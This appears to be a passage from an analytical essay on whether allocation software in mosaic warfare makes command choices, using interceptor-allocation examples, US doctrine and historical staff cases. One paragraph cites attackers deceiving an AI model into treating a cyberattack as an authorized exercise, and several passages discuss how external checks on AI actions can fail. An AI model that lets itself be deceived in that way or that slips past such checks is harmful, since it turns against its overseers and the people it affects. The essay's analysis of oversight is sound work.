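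A commander can prevent this by keeping the long-range missiles off the list of available forces until the attack on the base. The third wargame suggests that people can keep control of a campaign's overall shape while software does the pairing. The software composed the force packages, but the mosaic players decided when to concentrate. They first spread their forces over many risky tasks, then concentrated on the main missile sites with a larger margin of strength, then spread out again.

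The game was a weak test of scarcity, however, because Clark and colleagues assumed that the future force had solved its logistics problems and treated small units as expendable. Commanders in a long war would have to foresee each shortage to guard against it. It therefore seems right to count a set of pairings as a command choice when the pairings draw on the same scarce resource and nobody is tracking the total used.

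### Whether something without a will can command

Premise 5 seems true by definition if de facto command means settling choices that law or doctrine reserves to command, but a critic can reject that definition. Pigeau and McCann define command as an expression of human will, which software does not have.

They describe will as arriving at one's own decision and being determined to act on it despite opposition. Expressing it requires both motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with workers who protest by "working to rule", doing only what the rules require. Production slows because a business relies on its workers' good will to solve many small problems that no rule covers. Control software would have plenty of opportunity, but in that sense it always does only what its rules require, because it does not care whether the mission succeeds.

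Yet Pigeau and McCann's own table counts creating new structures as commanding, and they regard the chain of command as one of these structures. When software forms a cell that did not exist an hour ago and puts a lieutenant in charge of it, it seems to be doing something from the commanding column. This produces three claims that cannot all be true:

- Creating a new command structure is an act of command.
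- Control software creates new command structures.
- Only humans command.

Pigeau and McCann could deny that the software creates anything. They point out that algorithms "do not set their own initial conditions". People wrote the program and other people gave it tasks, so the new cell is only the output of an existing procedure. This reply preserves the idea that only humans command, but it credits the programmers with the creative part of the work. Some of the people expressing their will through the force would then be contractors who hold no commission and know nothing about the battle, which is not what the designers mean by human command.

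This answer also creates a problem for Pigeau and McCann's account of people. Human staffs follow a set planning procedure too, and Pigeau and McCann insist that devising courses of action within it takes creativity. They would have to explain why a plan is creative when a captain writes it but merely procedural when a program writes the same one. The captain's motivation might be the difference, but then their table could no longer distinguish commanding from controlling by what someone does.

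Or they could say that creating a structure counts as commanding only when a human does it. The software's work would then need its own category, because it would not be commanding and would not fit easily under controlling, which in the table means monitoring, carrying out and adjusting what already exists. Pigeau and McCann are not entirely strict about reserving command for humans, since they describe the result of giving authority to automated systems as "dangerous command".

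Anyone who defends the argument has to give up the claim that only humans exercise de facto command. The working definition already leaves out responsibility and leadership, and a defender has to leave out will as well. The argument does not imply that soldiers owe the program obedience, or that the officer who approved its plan is any less to blame for the result.

The defender must also keep premise 5 from covering too much. If a commander tosses a coin to decide which of two ships leads an attack, the coin settles a command choice, but nobody would say that the coin commands. The requirement of effective human revision deals with most such cases, because the commander knows both options and can ignore the coin. But chance can also settle a choice that nobody can revise, as when a storm scatters a fleet and leaves some ships with the wrong admiral. The defender can exclude these cases by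 requiring that whatever makes the choice compare options against a goal, as control software does when it scores bids against a task order.

The defender's position seems to require the fewest concessions of these, because the two sides can agree on everything that happens. Both can accept that a lieutenant leads the strike because a program put the units in that lieutenant's cell, and that the program had no will of its own. They disagree about what to call this, and anyone who wants to keep the word "command" for humans can replace premise 5 with the claim that software makes command choices that no human has made.

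### The two premises still in dispute

A supporter of mosaic warfare can accept that software makes some command choices first but reject premise 3 or premise 4, and so still hold that people command. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future forces, in effect rejects both premises in its plans for automated targeting. It intends to give the system the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds, so that human choices would shape the machine's output in advance. It also says that human judgment will remain the "ultimate authority", so people would have final approval. Annett and Giordano accept only the first safeguard, because they think final approval comes too late.

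The rest of the dispute is therefore about premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 depends on how much a commander's orders leave open, and premise 4 on whether a commander who approves a plan has really chosen what is in it.

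## How allocation software settles what an order leaves open

Premise 3 holds that a commander's orders do not already determine the choices that control software makes. Air defense is a good test of this premise because a small example shows all the choices, and because operations researchers have studied the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. In the defensive version of the problem, planners divide a limited stock of interceptors among incoming missiles to lose as little of value as possible. Kline (2017), in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, traces the problem to a 1957 talk by Flood and a 1958 paper by Manne.

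### Four interceptors and three sites

Suppose an airfield, a port and a town each have one missile approaching. The defenders have four interceptors and no time to get more. The commander's order ranks the airfield first, the port second and the town third.

The standard method is to choose the numbers of interceptors that minimize

Σ V(1 − p)^x, with Σ x ≤ N

Here Σ sums over all the sites, V is a site's value, and x is the number of interceptors assigned to the missile heading for it. The chance that one interceptor destroys its missile is p, and N is the number of interceptors available. One interceptor fails with probability 1 − p, so if interceptors fail independently, all x of them fail with probability (1 − p)^x. The method counts a site as lost if the missile gets through, so the sum is the value the defenders should expect to lose. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models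 for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Norkin (2026) derives the same expression from a more general model in which several missiles can attack each site.

Suppose p is 0.5 and a staff officer values the airfield at 10, the port at 6 and the town at 5. The best plan sends two interceptors to the airfield and one to each of the other sites, for an expected loss of 2.5 + 3 + 2.5 = 8. If the officer had valued the town at 2, the best plan would send two to the airfield, two to the port and none to the town, for an expected loss of 2.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.

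| Interceptors for airfield, port, town | Expected loss if the town is worth 5 | Expected loss if the town is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 9.25 | 6.25 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 11.6 | 8.6 |

The two best plans differ only in where the fourth interceptor goes. Assigning it to the port as a second interceptor cuts the expected loss there from 3 to 1.5, while assigning it to the town as the only interceptor saves half the town's value. The town therefore gets it only if someone has valued the town at more than 3. The town ranks third whether it is valued at 5 or at 2. The order ranks the port above the town but doesn't specify by how much, and the formula cannot run without that number.

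### The form of the objective

Instead of minimizing expected loss, a program could serve the sites strictly in order and move on only when a site has 90 percent protection. Three interceptors give the airfield 87.5 percent, so it gets the fourth too, and the port and the town get nothing. This is arguably the most literal reading of "airfield first", but the resulting plan has the highest expected loss of the four in the table. Lowering the threshold to 85 percent changes the allocation to 3, 1, 0, and lowering it to 75 percent changes it to 2, 2, 0.

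When planners find the relative value of sites hard to estimate, Norkin offers the alternative of maximizing the chance of stopping every missile. Any plan that leaves a site uncovered then scores zero, so the town gets an interceptor however little anyone values it. Planners don't have to assign the town a value, but losing it alone counts as much a failure as losing all three sites.

Uncertainty also requires a choice of objective. *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Park and El-Amine, 2023) compares objectives based on the average case, the worst case and regret. Suppose the staff think it equally likely that the town is empty, and worth 1, or still full of people, and worth 4. If the program uses the average, the town counts as 2.5 and is left undefended. If it uses the worst case, the town counts as 4 and the program sends an interceptor.

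The software has now produced three plans from the same order: 2, 1, 1; 2, 2, 0; and 4, 0, 0. All three comply with the order, since no site gets more interceptors than one ranked above it. Which plan the software produces depends on the site values and the objective, and the commander's order contains neither.

Even p, which looks like a technical estimate, can determine whether the town gets any defense. With the sites valued at 10, 6 and 2, the best plan is 3, 1, 0 when p is 0.3; 2, 2, 0 when it is 0.5; and 2, 1, 1 when it is 0.7. At 0.7, the first interceptor at the port is effective enough that a second would add less there than it would at the town. An engineer who revises p after a test may therefore change whether the town is defended without knowing about the town.

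### Who sets the numbers, and when

In current US air defense, commanders and their staffs decide much more than how assets rank. Under *JP 3-01*, the joint manual on countering air and missile threats, the joint force commander and staff list the critical assets for each phase of an operation. They rate each asset by how much the mission depends on it, how vulnerable it is and how likely the enemy is to attack it, weighting these criteria according to the commander's intent. They also assign each asset a level of protection, defined as the probability that it escapes mission-critical damage. The area air defense commander then allocates the available defenses, and the joint force commander approves the resulting list of defended assets.

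For ballistic missiles, the levels in *FM 3-01*, the US Army's air and missile defense manual of December 2020, run from 0 to 4. Level 4 is a nearly leak-proof defense, and level 0 means no active defense, with the commander accepting the risk. If the commander has put the town at level 0, the commander has decided to leave it undefended, and premise 3 is false for that choice.

This process is slow, however, and the list can go out of date during a battle. Under *JP 3-01*, the list is expected to change as interceptors run low, and a working group recommends revisions that go up to the joint force commander for approval. The group could not meet while three missiles were in the air. The levels also do not determine how to divide the interceptors when there are too few to meet them all. Planners could fill the highest-ranked site's requirement first or let every site fall a little short.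 The Army manual gives "less than 10-percent leakage" as an example of a design goal, and applying that goal strictly in order of rank would assign all four interceptors to the airfield.

The Army's manual also leaves more of the work to people than mosaic warfare would. It describes planning software for individual systems, such as the Patriot missile, but says that people must still combine different systems into one design by hand. Doing this work gives officers a chance to notice that the town has no cover, and control software that composed the whole defense would take the work away from them.

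People further away supply other numbers. Park (2021), in *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty*, notes that most information about military operations comes from training, tests, exercises, past events and personal experience. Analysts turn this information into estimates such as p, usually long before anyone knows which sites the enemy will attack. Developers probably choose the objective even earlier, because they have to write it into the program.

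Site values fall less clearly within anyone's expertise. *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, which uses US strategic missile defense as an example, has the defenders maximize the total surviving value of assets that include population centers, missile silos and military installations. Someone must therefore decide how many silos a city is worth, and neither an engineer's training nor a commander's ranking of the sites determines that number.

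In some cases it would be fair to say that the developers and analysts are commanding. If an analyst valued every town at zero, knowing that the program would then never defend one, the analyst chose to leave the towns undefended. But an analyst who set the town's value at 2 last year did not know that there would be three missiles and four interceptors. With six interceptors and the same values, the program would have assigned one to the town. The outcome depends on the values, p, the objective and the stock of interceptors, and the program may be the first place where all of them are combined. If no officer then sees the result in time to change it, the town will go undefended although nobody decided that it should.

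### The same choices inside an auction

In mosaic warfare, units would bid for tasks, and the commander might never see a number for the town, though the software could still use one. Suppose each interceptor in turn bids, for each site, the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss. If the town is valued at 2, the winning bids are 5 at the airfield, 3 at the port, 2.5 at the airfield and 1.5 at the port, which gives the 2, 2, 0 plan again. An officer reading the list of winners would see four sensible assignments, but not the losing bid of 1 that reflects the value placed on the town.

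The auction that Clark and colleagues describe would score several features of each unit at once, but they don't give the weights. A battery beside the town will tend to defend it if nearness counts heavily, but may go wherever its radar works best if likelihood of success counts heavily. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method for assigning interceptors in which explicit weights set how much each measure contributes to a pairing's score, so people can at least question them.

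The tasks that units get also depend on how the designers defined a bid, even when every unit reports accurate data. Suppose two drones, at kilometers 0 and 35 of a straight coast, have to inspect points at kilometers 10 and 20. The first drone wins the point at kilometer 10 because it is closer. If a bid is the extra distance a drone would fly, the first drone bids 10 for the second point, the other bids 15, and the first drone inspects both. If a bid is the drone's total distance, the first drone bids 20 and the other wins with 15. The first rule saves fuel, and the second gets both points inspected sooner. Choosing between these aims may be a commander's job, but here the designers' definition of a bid determines the choice.

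Roboticists have known for two decades that bidding rules encode objectives in this way. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, by Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, analyzed bidding rules for different team objectives. *Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination*, by Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2005), proposed what it describes as the first systematic way to derive a rule from a given objective. This supports the case for mosaic warfare, because designers could start from what commanders want and derive the bidding rules from that. But somebody has to state the objective first. According to DARPA's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs*, the program is still investigating the right language for bids and offers. If that language cannot express that a town is full of refugees, their presence cannot affect which bid wins.

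Like the strict-priority rule, the mosaic software would take tasks in order of priority, so its results would depend on how much coverage it counted as sufficient for each task. The commander's statement of acceptable risk could set that threshold, but only if someone had translated words such as "low risk" into a percentage. In the interceptor example, the difference between 85 and 90 percent can decide whether the port gets anything.

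### Larger problems

In a larger problem, most of the plan may hardly depend on the exact values assigned to sites, although every choice looks important with only three sites and four interceptors. The software sends each interceptor wherever it reduces the expected loss most, so a site gets none if its value is below a cutoff, which was 3 for the town. A small change in a site's value does not affect the plan if the value is far from the cutoff. With nearly any reasonable set of values, the software will defend the main airfield and leave an empty warehouse undefended.

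Near the cutoff, a small change in the value assigned to towns can have a large effect. If 100 copies of the example shared 400 interceptors and every town had the same value, lowering that value from 3.1 to 2.9 would leave all 100 towns without cover. Yet at 2.9, abandoning the towns instead of defending them reduces the expected loss by less than 1 percent, from 695 to 690. Real towns would not all have the same value, but a program that assigns values by category could give them the same one.

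Published sensitivity studies mostly measure the total, so they can miss this. *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors*, from the National Academies, models an attack on targets of unequal value. The total damage depends strongly on how well the weapons actually work but, for a given actual performance, depends little on what the planners assumed. That is reassuring if only the total matters, but it also means that quite different plans can score almost equally well, and the formula gives little basis for choosing between them.

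Large errors do affect the total. In the same analysis, 187 weapons that each have a 90 percent chance of destroying a target destroy 55.6 percent of the value of 1,000 targets. If losses before launch cut that chance to 20 percent, planners who keep their old plan destroy 17.1 percent of the value, while planners who recalculate destroy 29.9 percent, or 1.75 times as much. The gain comes from changing which targets get weapons. When the chance of success is low, it is better to send several weapons at the most valuable targets and give up on many others. Fast recalculation is therefore useful, but it is also when software is most likely to redistribute risk without anyone reviewing the result.

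The method of calculation can also affect the plan. Finding the best plan becomes very hard as the numbers grow, so programs have often used shortcuts. One of Kline's shortcuts runs in a fraction of a second and came within 6 percent of the best result on small problems. But if the town is worth 2.5, the plans 2, 2, 0 and 3, 1, 0 and 2, 1, 1 all fall within 4 percent of each other. A shortcut with a 6 percent margin could return any of them, so whether the town was defended would depend on a detail of the search.

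Better algorithms are removing that source of arbitrariness. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. But a solution is exact only for the values and objective that somebody supplied. Premise 3 is therefore true of an order that only ranks the sites, mainly for sites near the cutoff. A commander who wants to decide what happens to those sites has to include more than a ranking in the order.

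## The reply that people command through objectives, constraints and rules of engagement

In real orders, a commander gives not only a ranking but also a purpose, limits on losses and methods, rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom units may use force), and the conditions under which units must stop. A defender of mosaic warfare can argue that whoever sets all of these has already commanded, and that the software only fills in details.

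Commanders have always left details to other people. A general who orders a division to take a town by Friday doesn't choose which squad enters which street, and nobody concludes that the sergeants command the division. On this view, premise 3 requires too much. Orders only have to determine the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, which are the choices that make up command, and can leave the rest to whichever person or machine does it best.

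Hinote, a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force, divides the work along these lines in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024). Humans would decide whether to go to war, whether to use lethal force, in what area, over what period and under what rules, and when to break off early. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. He presents the list as hypotheses and expects some to be wrong.

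Hinote also argues that software could convey a commander's intent better than a written order does. Commanders often express themselves poorly in writing, and subordinates can't or don't ask what they meant. He proposes that the commander and staff develop "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and give them to subordinate headquarters before the fighting starts. A junior officer cut off by jamming would then still have a detailed version of what the commander wanted. Software also will not cross a boundary out of anger or ambition.

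This advantage is real for limits that a machine can measure, such as a line on a map or a number of missiles. It is weaker for limits such as "avoid excessive harm to civilians", where compliance depends on an estimate. Exact obedience is also a disadvantage when an order no longer fits the situation. The Army expects officers to depart from such orders. A lieutenant who notices that the order doesn't account for a town full of refugees can call headquarters, while software will flag the problem only if someone has designed it to detect problems of that kind.

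Hinote's own list also weakens the reply. Humans and machines would share the choice of strategy and tactics, and he imagines the Secretary of Defense using command algorithms to allocate scarce forces among the combatant commands, which is hard to call a detail.

The law is easier to satisfy. In *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders direct autonomous weapons through advance instructions, and argues that a device can remain under command if it is adequately connected to an identifiable person who directs it and answers for its behavior. A commander who wrote the limits would probably meet this test. But the person it identifies as accountable may never have considered the choice in question.

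### What each instrument can settle

A commander's instruments settle different things, and each leaves a different gap.

| Instrument | What the commander settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The purpose, and what counts as success | How much to give up elsewhere to achieve it |
| Priorities | Which task comes first | How far a lower task may suffer for a higher one |
| Risk limit | The most the commander will accept losing | Who bears the risk within that limit |
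| Rules of engagement | When, where and against whom units may use force | Which permitted targets they attack, and whom they protect |
| Stop condition | When units must halt or report | What they do before then, and what halting costs |

The gap in risk limits is easy to miss. Suppose a commander with twenty crewed boats accepts an expected loss of two. The software could expose every boat to a 10 percent chance of sinking, or send two boats to almost certain destruction and keep eighteen safe. Both plans stay within the limit, but most officers would want to make that choice themselves. The commander could close the gap by also capping the risk to any single boat, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

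Rules of engagement mainly restrict the use of force. They can stop software from striking a hospital, and they leave it no discretion over that choice. They do much less to prevent neglect, because leaving a friendly town without interceptors breaks no rule about whom to shoot.

Stop conditions limit how long a decision lasts when nobody can renew it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into executable clauses, which a "legal interlock" would apply before a system acts. In its fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact with its headquarters. The drone's authority to continue lapses at limits written into the mission plan, and a cancellation sent while it is out of contact takes effect when the link returns. This gives commanders some control over a machine they cannot contact, but a rescue drone that stops may leave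 someone stranded on a mountain.

### The interceptor example with one constraint

In the earlier example, the airfield, port and town were valued at 10, 6 and 2, and each interceptor had an even chance of success. The software assigned two of its four interceptors to the airfield, two to the port and none to the town, for an expected loss of 6.

Now suppose the commander adds that no site may go undefended. The best plan becomes 2, 1, 1:

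10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.5

The constraint raises the expected loss by 0.5. The town's chance of destruction falls from 100 to 50 percent, and the port's rises from 25 to 50 percent. In effect, the commander has ordered the software to value the town at 3 or more, without having to specify a number.

This result supports the reply. Four interceptors can be divided among three sites in fifteen ways. Only four of these follow the ranking, meaning that no site gets more interceptors than a site ranked above it, and only one of those four also covers every site. The ranking and the constraint together determine the plan, so the choice is the commander's again and premise 3 is false here.

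But the commander could do this only by foreseeing that the software might abandon the town. The constraint also leaves more plans open when there are more interceptors. With eight interceptors, five plans respect the ranking and cover every site. Across these plans, the port's chance of destruction ranges from 12.5 to 50 percent.

With fewer interceptors, the constraint adds more to the expected loss and then becomes impossible to meet. If only three are left, covering every site produces an expected loss of 9, compared with 7.5 for the best plan without the constraint. A commander who would accept an extra loss of 0.5 to protect the town might not accept an extra 1.5. If only two are left, no plan can satisfy the order. The software might drop the constraint and defend the airfield and the port, for an expected loss of 10, or it might report an error and launch nothing, for a loss of 18.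 Unless the commander has said what to do in this case, the software follows a fallback rule set by a developer.

The word "undefended" also needs a definition. One interceptor counts as a defense in this example, even if it has only a 10 percent chance of success. If the list of sites omits a refugee camp outside the town, the software can leave the camp exposed without violating the order.

Hinote's simulations could partly remove the need for foresight, because a rehearsal would bring up problems the commander had not thought of. In a rehearsal, a commander could see the 2, 2, 0 plan, object to it and choose 2, 1, 1 instead. The staff would learn that the commander values the town at more than 3, and many such choices would narrow down many values.

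This is probably the best answer to premise 3, but the staff could still draw the wrong lesson from that rehearsal, since the commander may have protected the town because a friendly government was meeting there. Hinote also expects surprises when an algorithm first runs in combat, such as software that uses up its best weapons too quickly because it miscalculates the probability of success. He would train people to notice such deviations and correct the software while it is still operating in combat. The reply then depends on people who can revise what the software does, as well as on the order.

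### Two proposals for building intent into software

Two articles from 2026 propose more systematic ways to make software follow a commander's wishes. One, by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense, describes a scheme of constraints and weights called Synthesized Command and Control, which treats a system's behavior as a spectrum. The slow-changing part contains the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and the fast-changing part contains reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the system's activity, A(f), according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The result is the system's behavior, S(f).

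The mathematics is more an illustration than a design. Annett and Giordano define S as the system's actual behavior in their text, but as supervisory constraints in their figure's caption. How fast something changes is also a poor guide to whether it expresses the commander's intent. If an analyst set the town's value at 2 last year and nobody has changed it since, it belongs to the slow-changing part, which the weights are supposed to preserve, even if the commander has never seen it.

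A lot therefore depends on who translates the intent into code. Annett and Giordano say that authority would shift from real-time decisions to "the design and calibration of decision environments", and that command would include configuring the constraints. They don't say whether a commander, a staff officer or a contractor would configure them. If the commander's staff sets the weights before each operation and the commander reviews the results, this is much like writing a detailed order. If a contractor sets them years earlier, the commander relies on the contractor's judgment about what to sacrifice.

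In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, instead proposes leaving the AI system as it is and putting a separate mechanism between it and its weapons. The system would have to pause for a set time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a human, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

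The check is outside the AI because an enemy may be able to deceive the AI. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers deceived a model into treating their operation as an authorized defensive exercise and used the model against about thirty organizations. A separate check, ideally anchored in hardware, would be harder to deceive, which is a good reason to want one. It would also keep reviewers from losing the decision by default when they are slow to respond.

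Somebody still has to translate a commander's authority into rules that the check can apply, including which actions are high-stakes, how long the pause lasts and which targets are critical. Oktenli wants people to decide what machines may do, but he doesn't say who should do this work. If a program office classified repositioning as harmless, it would be making that choice for every commander who later used the system, including one whose repositioned drones had been a convoy's only cover.

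Oktenli recognizes that harmless steps can add up to serious harm, and warns that a control which examines each action separately "cannot see the trajectory". His remedy doesn't fully answer this objection, because it still assigns authority to each proposed action according to its target. In the earlier missile example, software fired all 60 long-range missiles and left none for the enemy's main base. A check on each launch would have approved every one, because each shot was sensible on its own.

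A check on the running total of long-range missiles fired would work better. If the commander reserves 20 long-range missiles, the software can fire 40 at ordinary targets and use short-range missiles against the other 20 targets. It will destroy about 53 of the 60 targets instead of 54, and the force can still attack the base. Engineers can build similar limits for anything that someone has thought to count.

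The outside check has more trouble catching neglect. In the 2, 2, 0 plan, all four launches are permitted uses of a defensive weapon against an incoming missile. The town goes undefended because nobody proposes a launch to protect it, and the check examines only proposed launches. Aborting is not a safe default in air defense either, because if authorization arrives too late, the interceptors stay on the ground and all three missiles may get through.

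*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, distinguishes proposal authority from command authority. Proposal authority is the ability to submit a request, including its target and timing. Command authority, which has a narrow technical meaning here, is the ability to turn a request into an instruction that a machine can execute. Oktenli's check would restrict command authority, but the choice to abandon the town comes from proposal authority, because the software determines which requests reach the check.

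### What governments require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, accepts part of the reply. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) listed this January 2023 version as the latest in March 2026. The primer explains that human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise this judgment largely through orders given in advance.

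How much judgment is appropriate remains vague. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a "flexible" term, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for not clarifying the phrase when it revised the directive. Annett, Giordano and Oktenli object, in different words, that the department demands human involvement without saying how to ensure it.

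The directive appears not to cover software that only plans. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" and also unarmed platforms, which would include many of a mosaic force's sensor drones and decoys. A program that divides a force into cells and puts a lieutenant in charge of one could make a major command choice without coming under the directive.

Software connected to weapons is a harder case. The department calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Control software that chose targets and sent firing orders to unmanned boats would seem to fit this definition, at least if the software and the boats count as one system. Whether they do is arguable, because the department takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate dictionary.

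If an operator selects the targets, the system is only semi-autonomous. The operator may choose individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, is not enough. An order to destroy a known launcher would therefore count as selecting a target, but an order to destroy launchers of that type wherever they appear would not.

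Even in a semi-autonomous system, software may prioritize the selected targets and decide when to fire. If an operator selects ten targets and the force has six missiles, the order of attack determines which four survive. The policy thus leaves target selection to people but lets software allocate the missiles, which Army doctrine treats as a commander's decision.

The department does require a kind of stop condition, in that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, and otherwise stop or obtain further input. Most autonomous weapons also need special approval from senior officials. The department exempts supervised local defense systems that protect crewed installations from sudden or massed attacks by shooting at equipment, such as missiles, but these must still allow appropriate human judgment. The requirement for human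 judgment concerns the use of force, however, and the town's problem is that nobody uses force to defend it. One could stretch "where" to include the choice of which sites to protect, though the department does not say so.

International commitments are looser. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

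Mosaic warfare would easily satisfy the narrower version, because a commander writes the task orders and approves the plan. It might also satisfy the broader one, since Bessent did not say how much involvement is enough. His wording implies that software already makes some military decisions.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention military decisions. The written results of the leaders' September summit, as listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they do not mention military decisions either. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans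 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### How much of premise 3 survives

The reply defeats premise 3 wherever a commander has foreseen a choice, written a limit that settles it, and had someone translate that limit correctly. This covers many choices, including the overall aim, forbidden targets, reserves of scarce weapons and minimum protection for listed places. The premise still holds for how software distributes risk when several plans meet every limit, for orders that turn out to be impossible to satisfy together, and for anything nobody thought to specify.

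Commanders could shrink this remainder by adding constraints, but each one takes time to write and rules out some plans. If the constraints left only one plan, the software would have nothing to compose, and the force would lose the variety that is supposed to confuse the enemy. Mosaic warfare therefore depends on premise 3 being true in at least some cases.

Some forces with plenty of units may be able to use constraints to settle who is put at risk, leaving the machine only harmless choices, such as which of several similar drones acts as the decoy. This separation breaks down when units are scarce. With four interceptors and three missiles on the way, moving any interceptor from one site to another changes who is protected.

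## The reply that the software is only a staff

A defender of mosaic warfare can also reject premise 5, that whatever in fact makes command choices exercises de facto command. Human staff officers make such choices every day when they write the plans, work out which battalion gets which artillery and draft the orders that the commander signs. If premise 5 were true, the staff would command every large headquarters. Nobody believes this, the defender says, so software that does a staff's work doesn't command either.

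Doctrine gives the reply some support. A U.S. Army manual describes commanders as driving operations and staffs as amplifying them. Under the Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), the staff helps the commander exercise control, but the commander who orders a mission remains responsible for its outcome. The Army manual also quotes General George Patton, who estimated that devising a plan or issuing an order was about 5 percent of a commander's responsibility and that the other 95 percent was making sure, in person or through staff officers, that people carried out the order. By that estimate, software could write every plan and still leave the commander most of the job, although in a mosaic force it would also do much of the follow-up.

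Engineers also compare the software to a staff. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) lists "AI Staff Officer" among its index terms. A contributor to War on the Rocks would go further and treat AI agents as subordinates organized under commanders, with humans responsible for the risk.

The reply is right about responsibility, and premise 5 is consistent with that. Its weak point is the claim that nobody thinks staffs command, because historians have come close to saying that a staff did command in the case of two German generals.

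### Moltke and Ludendorff

On August 1, 1914, as Germany mobilized, Kaiser Wilhelm II took a vague message from London to mean that he could fight only Russia. According to HistoryNet, he called back Helmuth von Moltke, the Chief of the General Staff, and proposed marching the whole army east. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". In Barbara Tuchman's account, which Chicago Boyz (2018) reproduces, the plan had taken a year to prepare and relied on 11,000 trains running at ten-minute intervals. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, a famous earlier chief, would have given him a different answer.

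The Kaiser had formal authority over the General Staff, and *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany*, a chapter on Moltke's position, calls his power extensive and "almost unchecked". The General Staff had the weakest place in the peacetime military hierarchy, according to Stein (2021) in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*. But it wrote the war plans. In 1913 Moltke dropped the plan for a main deployment in the east, and from then on Germany could not in practice fight Russia without fighting France first.

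People later disputed whether Moltke's answer was true. Hermann von Staabs, a railway expert from the General Staff, argued in a 1925 book that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. Who was right hardly matters here, because if Moltke was right, his staff's earlier work had removed the choice, and if he was wrong, the Kaiser had no way to tell and Moltke's answer still settled the matter.

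The Kaiser kept some power. Over Moltke's protests, he halted a division that was about to enter Luxembourg, and he let the advance go ahead only after a telegram from London cleared up the misunderstanding that night. He could stop the plan but had no other plan to replace it, much like a commander who can reject everything the software proposes but can't plan an alternative without it.

Stein also points out, against the historian Gerhard Ritter, that Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the operational planning. Ritter, writing in the 1950s, saw a fateful opposition between German statecraft and the military's craft. Stein's correction is fair, since the leaders gave up this influence voluntarily. Still, someone can approve plans without noticing which option has disappeared from them.

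Erich Ludendorff is a clearer case. In August 1914 the high command chose him as chief of staff of the army defending East Prussia, and only then chose a retired general, Paul von Hindenburg, to command it. Ludendorff telegraphed orders to that army before the two men had met. From August 1916 they ran the whole German war effort, with Hindenburg as Chief of the General Staff and Ludendorff as his deputy. Ludendorff did most of the operational planning, including for the offensives of spring 1918, and Hindenburg usually approved his plans.

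Historians disagree about how passive Hindenburg was. Wolfram Pyta's 2007 biography presents him as a shrewd political operator rather than Ludendorff's puppet. Ludendorff had insisted on joint responsibility when he took his post in 1916, so some of his power was formal. But it would be strange to say that Hindenburg made the operational choices simply because he held the higher office. Some staffs have commanded in practice, so the fact that software resembles a staff cannot show that it does not command.

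### How a subordinate gains real authority

An economic model helps distinguish an ordinary staff officer from one like Ludendorff. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) imagine a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. Each has a favorite. At least one project would turn out very badly, so a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick blindly.

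The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. The superior has the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only he is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because she would otherwise have to do nothing or gamble. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

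(1 − E)e

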